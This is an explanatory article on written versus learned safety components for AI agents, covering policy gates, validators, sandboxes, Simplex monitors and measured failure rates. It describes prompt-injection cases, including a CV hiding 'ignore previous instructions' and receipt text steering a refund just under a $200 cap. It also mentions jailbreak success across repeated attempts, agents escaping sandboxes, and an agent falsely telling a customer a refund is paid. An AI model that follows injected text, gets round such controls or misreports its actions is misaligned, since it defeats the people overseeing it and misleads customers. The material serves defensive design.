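# Commercial pressure against non-learned safety components in AI products

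## What a non-learned safety component is

Products that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as chatbots, software agents and self-driving cars, combine a trained model with other parts. Some of these parts exist only to stop harmful outputs or actions. Examples include a filter that discards certain messages, a list of permitted operations, and a hard limit on speed or spending. Engineers can write such a part by hand or train it on data. Commercial pressure against the hand-written, or non-learned, kind is the set of incentives that lead a firm to leave these parts out, weaken them, or let customers switch them off.

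A *non-learned component* is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from written code or a written specification, with nothing fitted to data. A *learned guard* does a similar job with a trained model, either a classifier or a second language model, that judges whether an input, output or action is acceptable. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same line between "symbolic" and "neural" guardrails. It argues that written code can rule an action out by deduction, while a trained model's good record supports only an expectation about the next case. A firm can also use neither and rely on the main model's training.

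Retraining distinguishes a non-learned component from a learned guard. If a firm retrains every model in its product and changes nothing else, the non-learned component will give the same verdict as before on the same proposed action, while the learned guard may give a different one.

### One refund request, from message to payment

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service *agent*, a language model connected to *tools*. These tools are ordinary functions in the retailer's software that look up orders or pay refunds. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a $340 refund. The retailer lets the agent pay refunds below $200 on its own and wants a member of staff to handle anything larger.

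The message first goes through an *input filter*, code that inspects material before the model reads it. The filter might cap the message's length, reject unusual attachments or remove characters invisible to human readers. The model then reads what is left, together with the order record, and writes a request to use the refund tool.

At this point the request is only text. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, bases its design on this fact in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Because a language model can affect the outside world only through an ordinary program that runs the tools for it, AWS argues that controls belong in that program. The first control is a *parser*, code that accepts only text of a defined form and turns it into structured data. Here it requires the name of a real tool, an order number, and a numeric amount, so it rejects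 "roughly three hundred dollars".

The next component is the *policy gate*, which sits between the agent and its tools and permits or refuses each call according to written rules. AWS sells one. The sample rule in its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, lets the refund tool run only for a logged-in user with the role "refund-agent", and only for amounts below $200. The gate refuses the $340 call however persuasive the customer was. It refuses everything by default and each rule adds one permission, so the rules form an *allowlist*, a list of the only things permitted. If the machine really did arrive broken, the refusal is a *false block*, a refusal of something harmless and wanted, and the customer has to wait for staff to correct it.

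The sample rule uses the user's role, which comes from a login token the model cannot alter, and the amount, which comes from the model's own call. The gate can therefore confirm that the call is for $340, but it cannot check whether the machine was broken, or even whether the customer asked for that sum. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) identifies this as a limit of written rules, because the cap is an exact figure but the request is a sentence that has to be interpreted. If the model misreads a request for $15 as $150 and submits that amount, the payment goes through.

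A gate also checks only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the agent writes a script to add up receipts. If that script can reach the payment system over the network, it can bypass the gate. A *sandbox* prevents this. It is an environment in which the operating system limits which files and connections running code can reach.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out that their gate can refuse tool calls but cannot stop behaviour that occurs only in dialogue. The agent might fail to pay the $340 and still tell the customer that the money is on its way. To prevent this, the retailer needs an output *validator*, which is code that checks a proposed output or action against stated conditions before it takes effect. Here it could compare every amount in the reply with the payment record. The retailer could also replace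 the free text with a fixed template, which is one of six written mechanisms that Hong and colleagues catalogue. The other five are checks on the arguments of a tool call, constraints on the form of the output, rules about order (no other tool may run until the customer has logged in), limits on where information may flow, and a confirmation step that code triggers, so the model does not decide whether to ask.

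Last, a *monitor* can watch the whole session and take control away from the model. For example, after three refused calls, it could remove the agent from the conversation and give the customer a plain form that goes to staff.

### The Simplex pattern

Control engineering has a long history of using a monitor that hands control to something simpler, a design called *Simplex* that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation at Sha's university, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

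Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. The output must always be in the right order, and ideally it should arrive quickly. Engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot prove correct. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but never add, delete or change one. When it finishes, a few lines of code go through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or if time has run out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination gives correct answers with any fast program.

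An aircraft's steering commands are harder to check. Code often cannot determine whether a command is correct, but it can determine whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions the second controller can handle while the main one is in control.

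*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines safety mathematically. Let *x* be the state of the system, such as its position and speed. Engineers write each safety limit as a function φᵢ that must not fall below zero, and the allowed set *A* contains every state *x* with φᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 for all *i*. A state in *A* can still lead to an unavoidable violation. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in *A* because it has not hit anything, but braking cannot keep it there. The monitor therefore needs a smaller safe set *S* inside *A*, chosen so that a system starting in *S* under a given control law stays in *S* at all later times. The monitor takes the current state and the main controller's proposed command, and passes on a command as close to the proposal as safety allows.

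Hobbs and colleagues open with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The main controller here was a human, which illustrates that the safety proof does not depend on how the main controller works. The proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after each update, which is a large attraction for a firm that replaces its AI model every few months. However, the guarantee holds only if the equations describe the aircraft accurately enough. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must run in time.

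The refund gate is a Simplex system with a very easy fallback, since refusing a payment leaves the money where it was. A car on a motorway can't safely do nothing, so its fallback has to be able to drive competently, if only in a limited way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex design for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The learned controller drives, a monitor watches it, and a verified safe controller takes over when the monitor detects a violation. The paper is a research agenda, so it offers a design but no results from the road.

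Driving is also where firms have gone furthest towards the *end-to-end model*, one trained system that goes from raw input to final action with no hand-written steps between. Older driving software uses separate stages to find objects in the camera images, plan a path, and turn that path into steering and braking. *Why "End-to-End" AI Will Always Need Deterministic Guardrails* (Bhanot, 2026), an opinion article, concedes that information can be lost between these stages. The first stage might report a pedestrian 50 metres ahead moving at 3 miles per hour but omit that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, a detail that an end-to-end model can keep.

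Such a model can still be followed by a written check, because the check acts on the final command, outside the model. In Bhanot's demonstration program, the map gives a road's speed limit as 35 miles per hour, but a vandalised sign reads 85. The model outputs a command of 85, and the validator cuts it to 40, the mapped limit plus a margin of five. This works as long as the map is right. If roadworks lowered the limit to 20 yesterday but the map still shows 35, the validator will let 40 through.

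### Prompt injection

An attacker can also cause the agent to make mistakes through *prompt injection*, which is text in material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

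Web software once had a comparable flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a form field. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, because a prompt is a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from which the model predicts the next token, and that the flaw may never be fully fixed. Filters with written rules do little to help, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. David C's main advice is to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that are not language models. Attackers already use prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI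 assistants as well as their users.

In the refund case, a customer might attach a receipt with hidden text saying that a manager has approved $900. The model may accept this and request $900, which the gate will block. If the hidden text asks for $199 instead, the refund will go through. The gate limits the loss on each call but does not detect fraud.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

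Vendors tend to call written rules "deterministic", which means that the same input always gives the same output. The word doesn't distinguish rules from trained models, which can also be deterministic if engineers set them to always pick the most probable next token (greedy decoding).

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* why this does not turn a model into a fixed rule. They made small language models the last check before irreversible actions, such as refunds above an approval limit. Each model worked through a queue of ten items, and releasing the seventh was forbidden. In one version of the queue, the third item had the same kind of restriction, but someone with authority had lifted it, so releasing it was correct. In the other version, the third item was ordinary. For the worst-affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning,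 the single correct exception raised forbidden releases from 84 to 813 in 1,536 runs. The effect persisted under greedy decoding.

The models in these main tests had to infer the rule from the records because their instructions did not state it. The size of the effect may not carry over to an agent with clear instructions, but its direction probably does. In a separate telecom test with an explicit rule, all four models broke the rule more often after a correct exception. Tian and colleagues also used training to raise safe rates to 99.9% or better in twelve models, which is a good result but still a measured frequency. A rule in Cedar, the permission language behind AWS's gate, returns the same answer for the seventh refund whatever happened to the third, because earlier refunds are not part of its input.

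The drawback is that two refunds of $170 on one order will both pass. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can use a session's history, but this means even written rules can give results that vary with timing. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's warning about this, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers stops the third.

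*Independence* depends on what a check shares with the main model. A second language model that reads the same conversation also reads the attacker's hidden text, so WorkOS argues that it mostly gives the attacker another model to manipulate. WorkOS sells access-control software and has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds wherever the second model sees the attacker's words. Written code can also lack independence. If the agent can edit the file that sets the $200 limit, the limit works only as long as the agent doesn't change it.

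A part is *interpretable* if a person can read it and predict what it will do. AWS chose Cedar partly for this reason, but one of its own examples shows how a reader could mispredict a rule's effect. A discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but it permits an order of 73 limited-edition units that the old one blocked. AWS's analysis software catches the change, but a human reader could easily miss it. Some learned parts are also easy to read. A fraud score may simply add up five weighted facts, but it is still learned if the firm fitted the weights to past cases.

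### Hard cases

Many firms put the refund limit in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A trained model applies the limit, so by the retraining test the safeguard is learned. Hong and colleagues found that agents with rules only in the prompt broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Better models break fewer rules. In one customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut violations from 52% to 20% of runs. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that putting organisational rules in the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. That experiment withheld facts that the models needed to apply the rules, so some of the remaining failures come from missing information. The system in *PolicyGuard* (2026) moves the company's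 policy to a second language model that checks each action beforehand, so the check is separate but still depends on a trained model.

A written policy that a language model has translated into code is harder to classify. In AWS's product and in the system of Mondl and colleagues, a language model drafts Cedar rules from plain English, and ordinary code checks the draft for errors of form and for contradictions. Mondl and colleagues add another language model that compares the draft with the original text. Hong and colleagues class systems that use language models to write their guardrails as neural, on the grounds that nobody can reason formally about how the rules were produced. That seems right for a system that writes a new rule for every request. But if the firm saves the rules and someone can read them before they take effect, the saved policy counts as non-learned, because retraining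 the drafting model doesn't change it until the firm runs the translation again. The translation can still be wrong. If the draft has $2,000 where the original has $200, it is still well formed, and the gate will enforce it. This is one source of the *specification gap*, the difference between what a written rule forbids and what its writers wanted to prevent.

A classifier with a fixed threshold on its score is still a learned guard. According to the AWS page *Example configurations, results, and scores*, AWS's content filter rates a text between 0 and 1 for categories such as violence, and the customer picks the score above which a text counts as a violation. The written rule only compares a learned score with that threshold, so it guarantees that any text scoring above the threshold is blocked, but an attacker who rewords a message may lower its score.

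The effect of a rule based on a classifier's score on other rules depends on how the firm combines them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes policies that combine limits on inputs with classifier scores. If a refund must be below $200 *and* have a low attack score, the classifier can only add refusals, and the cap holds even when the score is wrong. If a low score instead unlocks refunds of up to $1,000, a score that is wrongly low can let through a refund above the $200 cap.

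A network trained on examples to reject paths too sharp for the tyres is still a learned component, even though the limit comes from physics. It contains only an approximation of the limit, and retraining can shift it. If written code does the final calculation, the checker applies the limit itself, and retraining doesn't change it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even the fallback controller to be a neural network, and uses checks during operation instead of proving in advance that the fallback is safe. In its case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks guaranteed that the aircraft did not collide. The guarantees that the validation layer in Waymo's robotaxis can offer likewise depend on how much of the final decision rests on written code.

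### Why a firm might remove one

Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that developers disable the protection entirely when policies are too narrow. In the refund case, a retailer has good reason to repair the rule instead, because it pays for the gate and keeps the money the gate saves. By contrast, a validator that stops a car from hitting a cyclist, or a sandbox that keeps a stranger's records private, takes engineering time and sometimes blocks legitimate actions, while much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product. A firm may therefore drop a written safeguard because the trained model has become good enough that the safeguard no longer adds anything, or because the harm it still prevents would fall on other people. The question is which of these explains actual removals.

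## What written rules guarantee and where they fail

The refund gate guarantees that no refund of $200 or more goes out through the refund tool, whatever the customer writes and whatever the model concludes from it. A *guarantee* here means that, for every input, no action of a specified kind takes effect. Testers measure a *failure rate* by running a set of bad inputs past a guard and counting how many get through, so the result applies to new inputs only as far as they resemble the ones tested.

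A test with no successful attacks can only limit how high the true success rate is likely to be. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model across 129 browser scenarios. If the true rate were 2.3%, a random sample of 129 would still show no successes about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out rates up to roughly that level. With 6,000 failed attacks in a row, the same calculation gives about 0.05%. Both estimates assume that attackers pick their attempts at random from the same pool as the testers, which they don't. The software developer Willison (2026), writing about some 6,000 failed injection attempts, thought that training had made these attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

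### What a guarantee assumes

The claim about refunds holds only if the gate's code is correct, every refund passes through the gate, and the code can observe the condition it is meant to check.

A gate can give the same answer to the same input every time and still be wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, hand-wrote deterministic gates for a simulated airline's customer service agent and compared each refusal with the correct handling of the case. The gate on cancellations refused 161 tool calls and was right every time, while the gate on baggage changes refused 42 and was wrong in 40. The gates also let a call through whenever their own code crashed, which avoids false blocks but means the rules are not enforced during a crash. The gate that Mondl and colleagues built instead blocks everything on an error.

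Language models that draft rules add errors of their own. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn written airline and retail policies into rules, then ran mechanical checks on the drafts. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The draft rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no user could log in. Another draft required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail ones for structural faults like these. A rule that passes such checks may still misstate the policy.

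The assumption that every action passes through the gate is hardest to maintain for agents that can write and run code. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on such agents. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warned that an agent might find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls themselves, and so escape its sandbox. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration.

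The cancellation gate, for example, checks observable conditions by reading the fare type, booking time, insurance and flown segments from the airline's database. In one test, a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this case correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16. Reddy and colleagues point out that a sterner prompt could not have helped, because the model had the right rule but the wrong facts.

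Hong and colleagues examined how many requirements meet this condition in policies for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share ranged from 17 of 18 for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, whose policy the team had generated with language models. Nearly all the enforceable requirements needed only simple checks. The study covered only three policies, so 74% is a rough guide to what a firm would find in its own.

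Even a sound gate guarantees only that the forbidden action does not happen. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept proposing changes that the gate refused and never found a permitted way to finish.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a learned guard misses 8% of bad calls, and an attacker can try as often as they like. If each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

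1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. That chance passes 50% on the ninth attempt and reaches 92% after 30. Repeated attempts do not weaken a guarantee. If the gate refuses every refund of $200 or more, it will refuse a $340 request however many times the attacker submits it.

Real attempts are not independent, because they share a target. A guard may often miss one kind of trick and almost never miss another. In the extreme case, 8% of tricks always work and 92% never do, so an attacker who repeats one trick ten times still has only an 8% chance. More generally, if the miss rate *q* varies between situations, the average of (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the chance of blocking all *n* attempts, is at least as large as (1 − *q*)ⁿ calculated from the average *q*. The simple formula therefore overstates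 the attacker's chances. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the two-part version of this result for any chain whose parts must all succeed. The result applies to a defender who needs every block to hold, and who therefore benefits when successful blocks tend to occur together.

Measurements fit this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. But 63% is still a poor result for a system that must never fail. Newer models do much better. In a general Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

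Attackers who adapt to a particular guard generally succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks suggests. A published failure rate doesn't account for this adaptation, or for the dependence between attempts, which has the opposite effect and helps the defender against someone who repeats.

### A trained guard, measured

The 8% figure comes from an AWS experiment reported in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used simulated business systems, each with a database and tools that software can reset after every trial. The researchers wrote ten kinds of rules, including spending limits, forbidden hours, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. A typical rule forbids transfers over $500. Half of the 1,374 test episodes had requests that led to a violation, and the other half had harmless requests. Every violating call used a tool that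 the agent had permission to use, so a guard had to check the details of the call to detect the violation.

The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The guard was Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, which the team trained for ten rounds. In each round, an attacking model wrote new requests, and the system ran the resulting calls in the simulation. The guard then learned from a balanced set of good and bad calls that included its own mistakes. In each pair of figures below, the first is for scenarios similar to those used in training, and the second is for groups of scenarios left out of training.

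| Set-up | Bad requests that led to a violation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Trained guard checking proposed calls | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The top row is near 100% mainly because the team built the test from requests that had led an uninformed agent into a violation. The other two rows are more informative. Putting the policy in the prompt prevents most violations, and the trained guard prevents about 40% of those that remain while refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison is not quite even, because an agent that knows the policy can revise its plan, while the guard only judges calls that another agent has already proposed.

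The guard's failure rate also depends heavily on the sample. On VIOLA, a separate collection of records from teams of agents, the guard missed 19% of violating runs and blocked something in 12 of 18 harmless ones. In a small pilot with simulated tool responses, it missed only 2%. A firm that buys this guard would have to measure the rate again on its own traffic.

Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that rule-checking code could decide, but did not compare their guard with such code. They say that a firm with complete written checks can use them directly. They justify training a guard by saying that many firms have a policy in prose but no code to match, or lack some of the necessary facts before the call runs. That is a fair reason to use a guard for the harder rules, but a $500 transfer limit can be checked against the amount in the call. A firm that relies on the guard for that limit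 accepts misses that a one-line comparison would eliminate.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The NCSC argues for written safeguards on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. In the December 2025 post on prompt injection, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a highly privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack.

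An attacker who can steer the model can in effect use every tool the model can use. A designer should therefore estimate the worst case by asking what would happen if a stranger had those tools, and use written safeguards to cut the list down. David C quotes a simple rule for doing so, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to the payment tool until it had finished. Code can apply this rule without judging whether the email is malicious, because the rule depends only on who sent it.

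David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries and the refusals may reveal the attack early. If the gate logs its refusal of the $340 refund, staff can also notice the customer who then tries $250 and $210.

### The specification gap

A rule guarantees only what is written in it. The specification gap between the rule and its writers' intention can make the rule too strict, too lenient, or both in different cases.

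Yu and colleagues tested their gate on a banking agent that reads files containing hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. The policy allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account in 288 trials, but in eight of them the agent instead sent the money to someone already in the history, an unwanted payment that the policy permitted. The same rule blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. Dropping the transaction history from the rule would have stopped the eight unwanted payments, but it would also have blocked legitimate payments when a user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month".

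Wording a requirement precisely enough to enforce can change what it requires. The airline policy that Hong and colleagues studied says the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest a version that code could enforce, in which the compensation tool stays locked until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Under that version, a customer who writes "I want my money back for the hotel" would get nothing, despite having clearly asked. Critics of written rules call this brittleness, and the driving-software company Wayve makes the same criticism of written safety logic.

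The compensation rule depends on common sense, one of four kinds of requirement that none of Hong and colleagues' written mechanisms could enforce as originally worded. The others are keeping to a tone or persona, making no unsupported statements, and following a conversational procedure. Engineers can make some of these enforceable by rewording the rule or changing the design, for example by giving each stage of a booking conversation to a separate agent to keep the stages in order. Other requirements are harder to enforce. A medical assistant that must avoid giving medical judgement can break the rule in any number of ordinary sentences that contain no forbidden word. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives an example involving actions, in which an agent reads a document and then sends an email. The email may be the summary that the user asked for or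 a theft of the document's contents, and a simple rule about reading and sending treats both alike.

### Harm that depends on earlier steps

An action may also be harmless after one series of steps and harmful after another. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with office tasks. Each of its 100 main cases is a pair in which the agent takes the same final action, but earlier steps make it a violation in one version and acceptable in the other. In one pair, an agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The harmful version of the form combines details that identify individual customers with their purchase histories, while the harmless version contains only totals.

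A language model that saw only the final action and the policy caught 9% of the violations. When it also received the earlier steps and the relevant business records, and had to work out the current state from them, it caught 96% and allowed 94% of the harmless twins. Among the existing kinds of guard that Cong and colleagues tested, keyword filters and rules that examine one step at a time caught no violations. Rules with access to the earlier steps caught 8%, a language model acting as a judge caught 33%, and GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason over the run, caught 61%.

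Written rules did badly here, partly because the team selected cases in which no single step reveals the problem. Llama Guard 3, a trained content filter, also missed all of them. The rules lacked information about the state of the work, which engineers can often supply. In one case, an order notice goes to the wrong contact, and in another, the agent publishes a promotion without approval. If the order record holds the verified contact and the publishing system records approvals, a policy gate can check them before it permits the call. The partner form is harder because the gate would have to track which data went into each field, and it would probably need a learned guard to recognise identifying details in free text.

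### False confidence

Written rules can make a system look safer than it is. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, agents with gates broke none of the enforceable requirements, but the team used the same rules to block violations and to count them, so the count had to be zero. Yu and colleagues scored their compiled gate against a separate reference version of the same policies. Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed the airline's records, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The remaining violations show that two encodings of one policy can disagree. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a system of written rules for agents' tools, warns that such rules are "an executable policy specification" and do not prove that the policy is complete.

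A firm that sees a clean log may relax its other precautions, for example by giving the agent more tools or fewer human reviews. But a log of refusals contains nothing about harms that no rule describes. Records of outcomes can mislead in the same way. When Cong and colleagues audited four weeks of a real company's marketing agent, they found that 92% of tasks succeeded and 8% of workflows ended in a violation, but a violation remained possible in 61% of risky runs. Much of this unresolved risk came from steps such as putting internal pricing in a draft that had not yet left the company.

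Learned guards encourage false confidence too, as the reports of zero successful attacks show. An auditor can at least read a written rule's condition and look for what it omits. Reddy and colleagues found the fault in their baggage gate by checking its refusals one by one.

### Which guard for which job

A written rule is the better guard when its writers can name the harmful action in advance and the deciding facts are in the tool call or in records that the agent cannot change. Its advantage grows when one failure would do serious harm or an attacker can keep trying. Payment limits, access to other people's records and data deletion often meet these conditions. Written rules suit agents with a narrow job better than general assistants. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 test suites for agent safety and found only five with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, all for agents with a specific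 task. A separate gate adds little where the tool already enforces the rule. In Reddy and colleagues' retail test, where the tools rejected forbidden calls, extra gates brought no improvement.

A learned guard is better when the harm depends on meaning or context, when nobody can list the bad cases, and when the firm can tolerate an occasional miss. It can check whether a reply gives medical advice or an email leaks a document. It is also the practical choice for a policy written only in prose, at least until someone turns the important parts into code.

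Most products face both sorts of harm, so Díaz and colleagues recommend using both written rules and trained models. In their design, a policy engine outside the model might block any purchase above $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Trained models look for signs of attack in inputs, outputs and plans, and a suspicious plan can trigger stricter rules. The NCSC likewise lists classifiers and "deterministic provers" among the extra safeguards for higher-risk uses in its August advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace the August advice.

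In the refund case, the gate limits the size of each loss, and the learned guard reduces the number of losses. Suppose ten fraudulent requests arrive for $199 each, just under the gate's limit. A learned guard that misses 8% of such requests would let through 0.8 of them on average, at an expected cost of about $159. With the gate alone, all ten would go through, for a total of $1,990, unless another rule limited the number of refunds. With the guard alone, a single miss could cost whatever the attacker asked for.

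Adding guards helps less when they fail on the same attacks. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, explains that engineers may multiply the failure probabilities of successive barriers only if the barriers fail independently. If two guards each miss 8% of attacks and fail independently, both would miss 0.64%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. In that study, the failures of paired defences had correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. With those correlations, two guards that each miss 8% of attacks would both miss between 2.8% and 6.2%. Most of the correlation disappeared when the study compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests that some attacks are hard for every defence that depends on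 the same model.

Dependence between attempts thus helps a defender, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. Dependence between stacked guards hurts, because the attacker has to get past all of them, and an input that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest. A written gate therefore works well alongside a learned guard. It does not read the conversation, so a sentence that deceives the guard does not change the gate's limit. Both can still fail if they rely on the same bad data. For example, if an order record wrongly shows a coffee machine as returned, both may approve the refund.

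## What fixed rules cost to run, maintain and live with

A firm that protects an agent with both a written gate and a learned guard pays for both. Any guard has four costs: the time and computing it adds to each request, the work of building it, the work of keeping it correct as the product changes, and the business the firm loses when the guard blocks something harmless or makes a feature unusable. Plain written rules add very little delay, despite the common complaint that they slow a product down, and their upkeep and the function lost to them cost far more.

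### Delay and computing

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed six published guards on the same simulated household robot. The robot received 300 harmless instructions and 300 dangerous ones, such as starting a fire. Five jailbreak methods had disguised or reworded the dangerous instructions. The figures below are for runs in which GPT-4o, an older model, planned the robot's actions. The guards ranked in the same order when a second model did the planning.

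| Guard | How it decides | Guard time per task | Attacks that ended in harm | Harmless instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | – |
| AgentSpec | Written rules only | 0.00 s | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading text only, before planning | Trained classifier | 0.12–0.60 s (range for all the trained classifiers) | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| RoboSafe | Rules plus a language model | 22.81 s | 5.8% | 91.0% |

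AgentSpec only matches text and the states of objects, which took less than a hundredth of a second per task. Wang and colleagues also class RoboSafe and RoboGuard as rule-based, but both call a language model while the robot works. RoboGuard uses it to turn general safety rules into formal conditions for each room, which took 7.59 seconds per task. RoboSafe uses it to reason about every movement. Nearly all the time in both systems goes to the language model, so timing either one could make rules look slower than they are.

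AgentSpec was the fastest guard but gave the weakest protection. It did not intervene in 80% of the attacks, because its rules did not cover what the robot was about to do. The trained classifier prevented more harm and blocked slightly fewer harmless instructions, so it was the better choice for this job despite taking a fraction of a second longer. RoboSafe had the best figure for harm, but partly because it stopped the robot from doing most things. The robot completed only 11% of its harmless tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% when it had no guard.

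A guard can also waste time by acting late. AgentSpec checks each movement just before the robot makes it, so the robot has already finished planning and may have carried out half the task. By the time AgentSpec stopped a task, the run had taken 51% to 115% as long as an unguarded one. Llama Guard, which read the instruction before planning began, stopped tasks after 2% to 6% of the unguarded run's time.

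Learned guards for software agents vary widely in speed. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check every tool call before it runs. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, compared with about 0.9 for two rival guards. An average task had 4.2 checks, which together took 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) timed guards that read a firm's written policy along with the text they judge. The fastest averaged 0.23 seconds, their own guard took 0.75, and a small model that wrote out its reasoning first took 8.4. A half-second delay that hardly matters in a refund conversation would matter a great deal in a car.

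Yu and colleagues compared their NOMOS gate, whose rules a language model drafts in advance, with a verifier built like PolicyGuard, which calls a language model before every action that changes a record. They ran a customer-service agent through 50 airline tasks, five times each, first with the gate and then with the verifier.

The gate took 3 microseconds per decision and made no model calls. The verifier made 347 calls over the 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The agent completed 47.6% of attempts with the gate and 47.2% with the verifier. It completed 32.0% of tasks on all five attempts with the gate and 38.0% with the verifier, but with only 50 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. When the team gave the verifier a local model, the share of tasks completed on all five attempts fell to 16.0%. A firm that chooses a verifier therefore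 has to keep paying for a good model, while the gate works the same with any agent.

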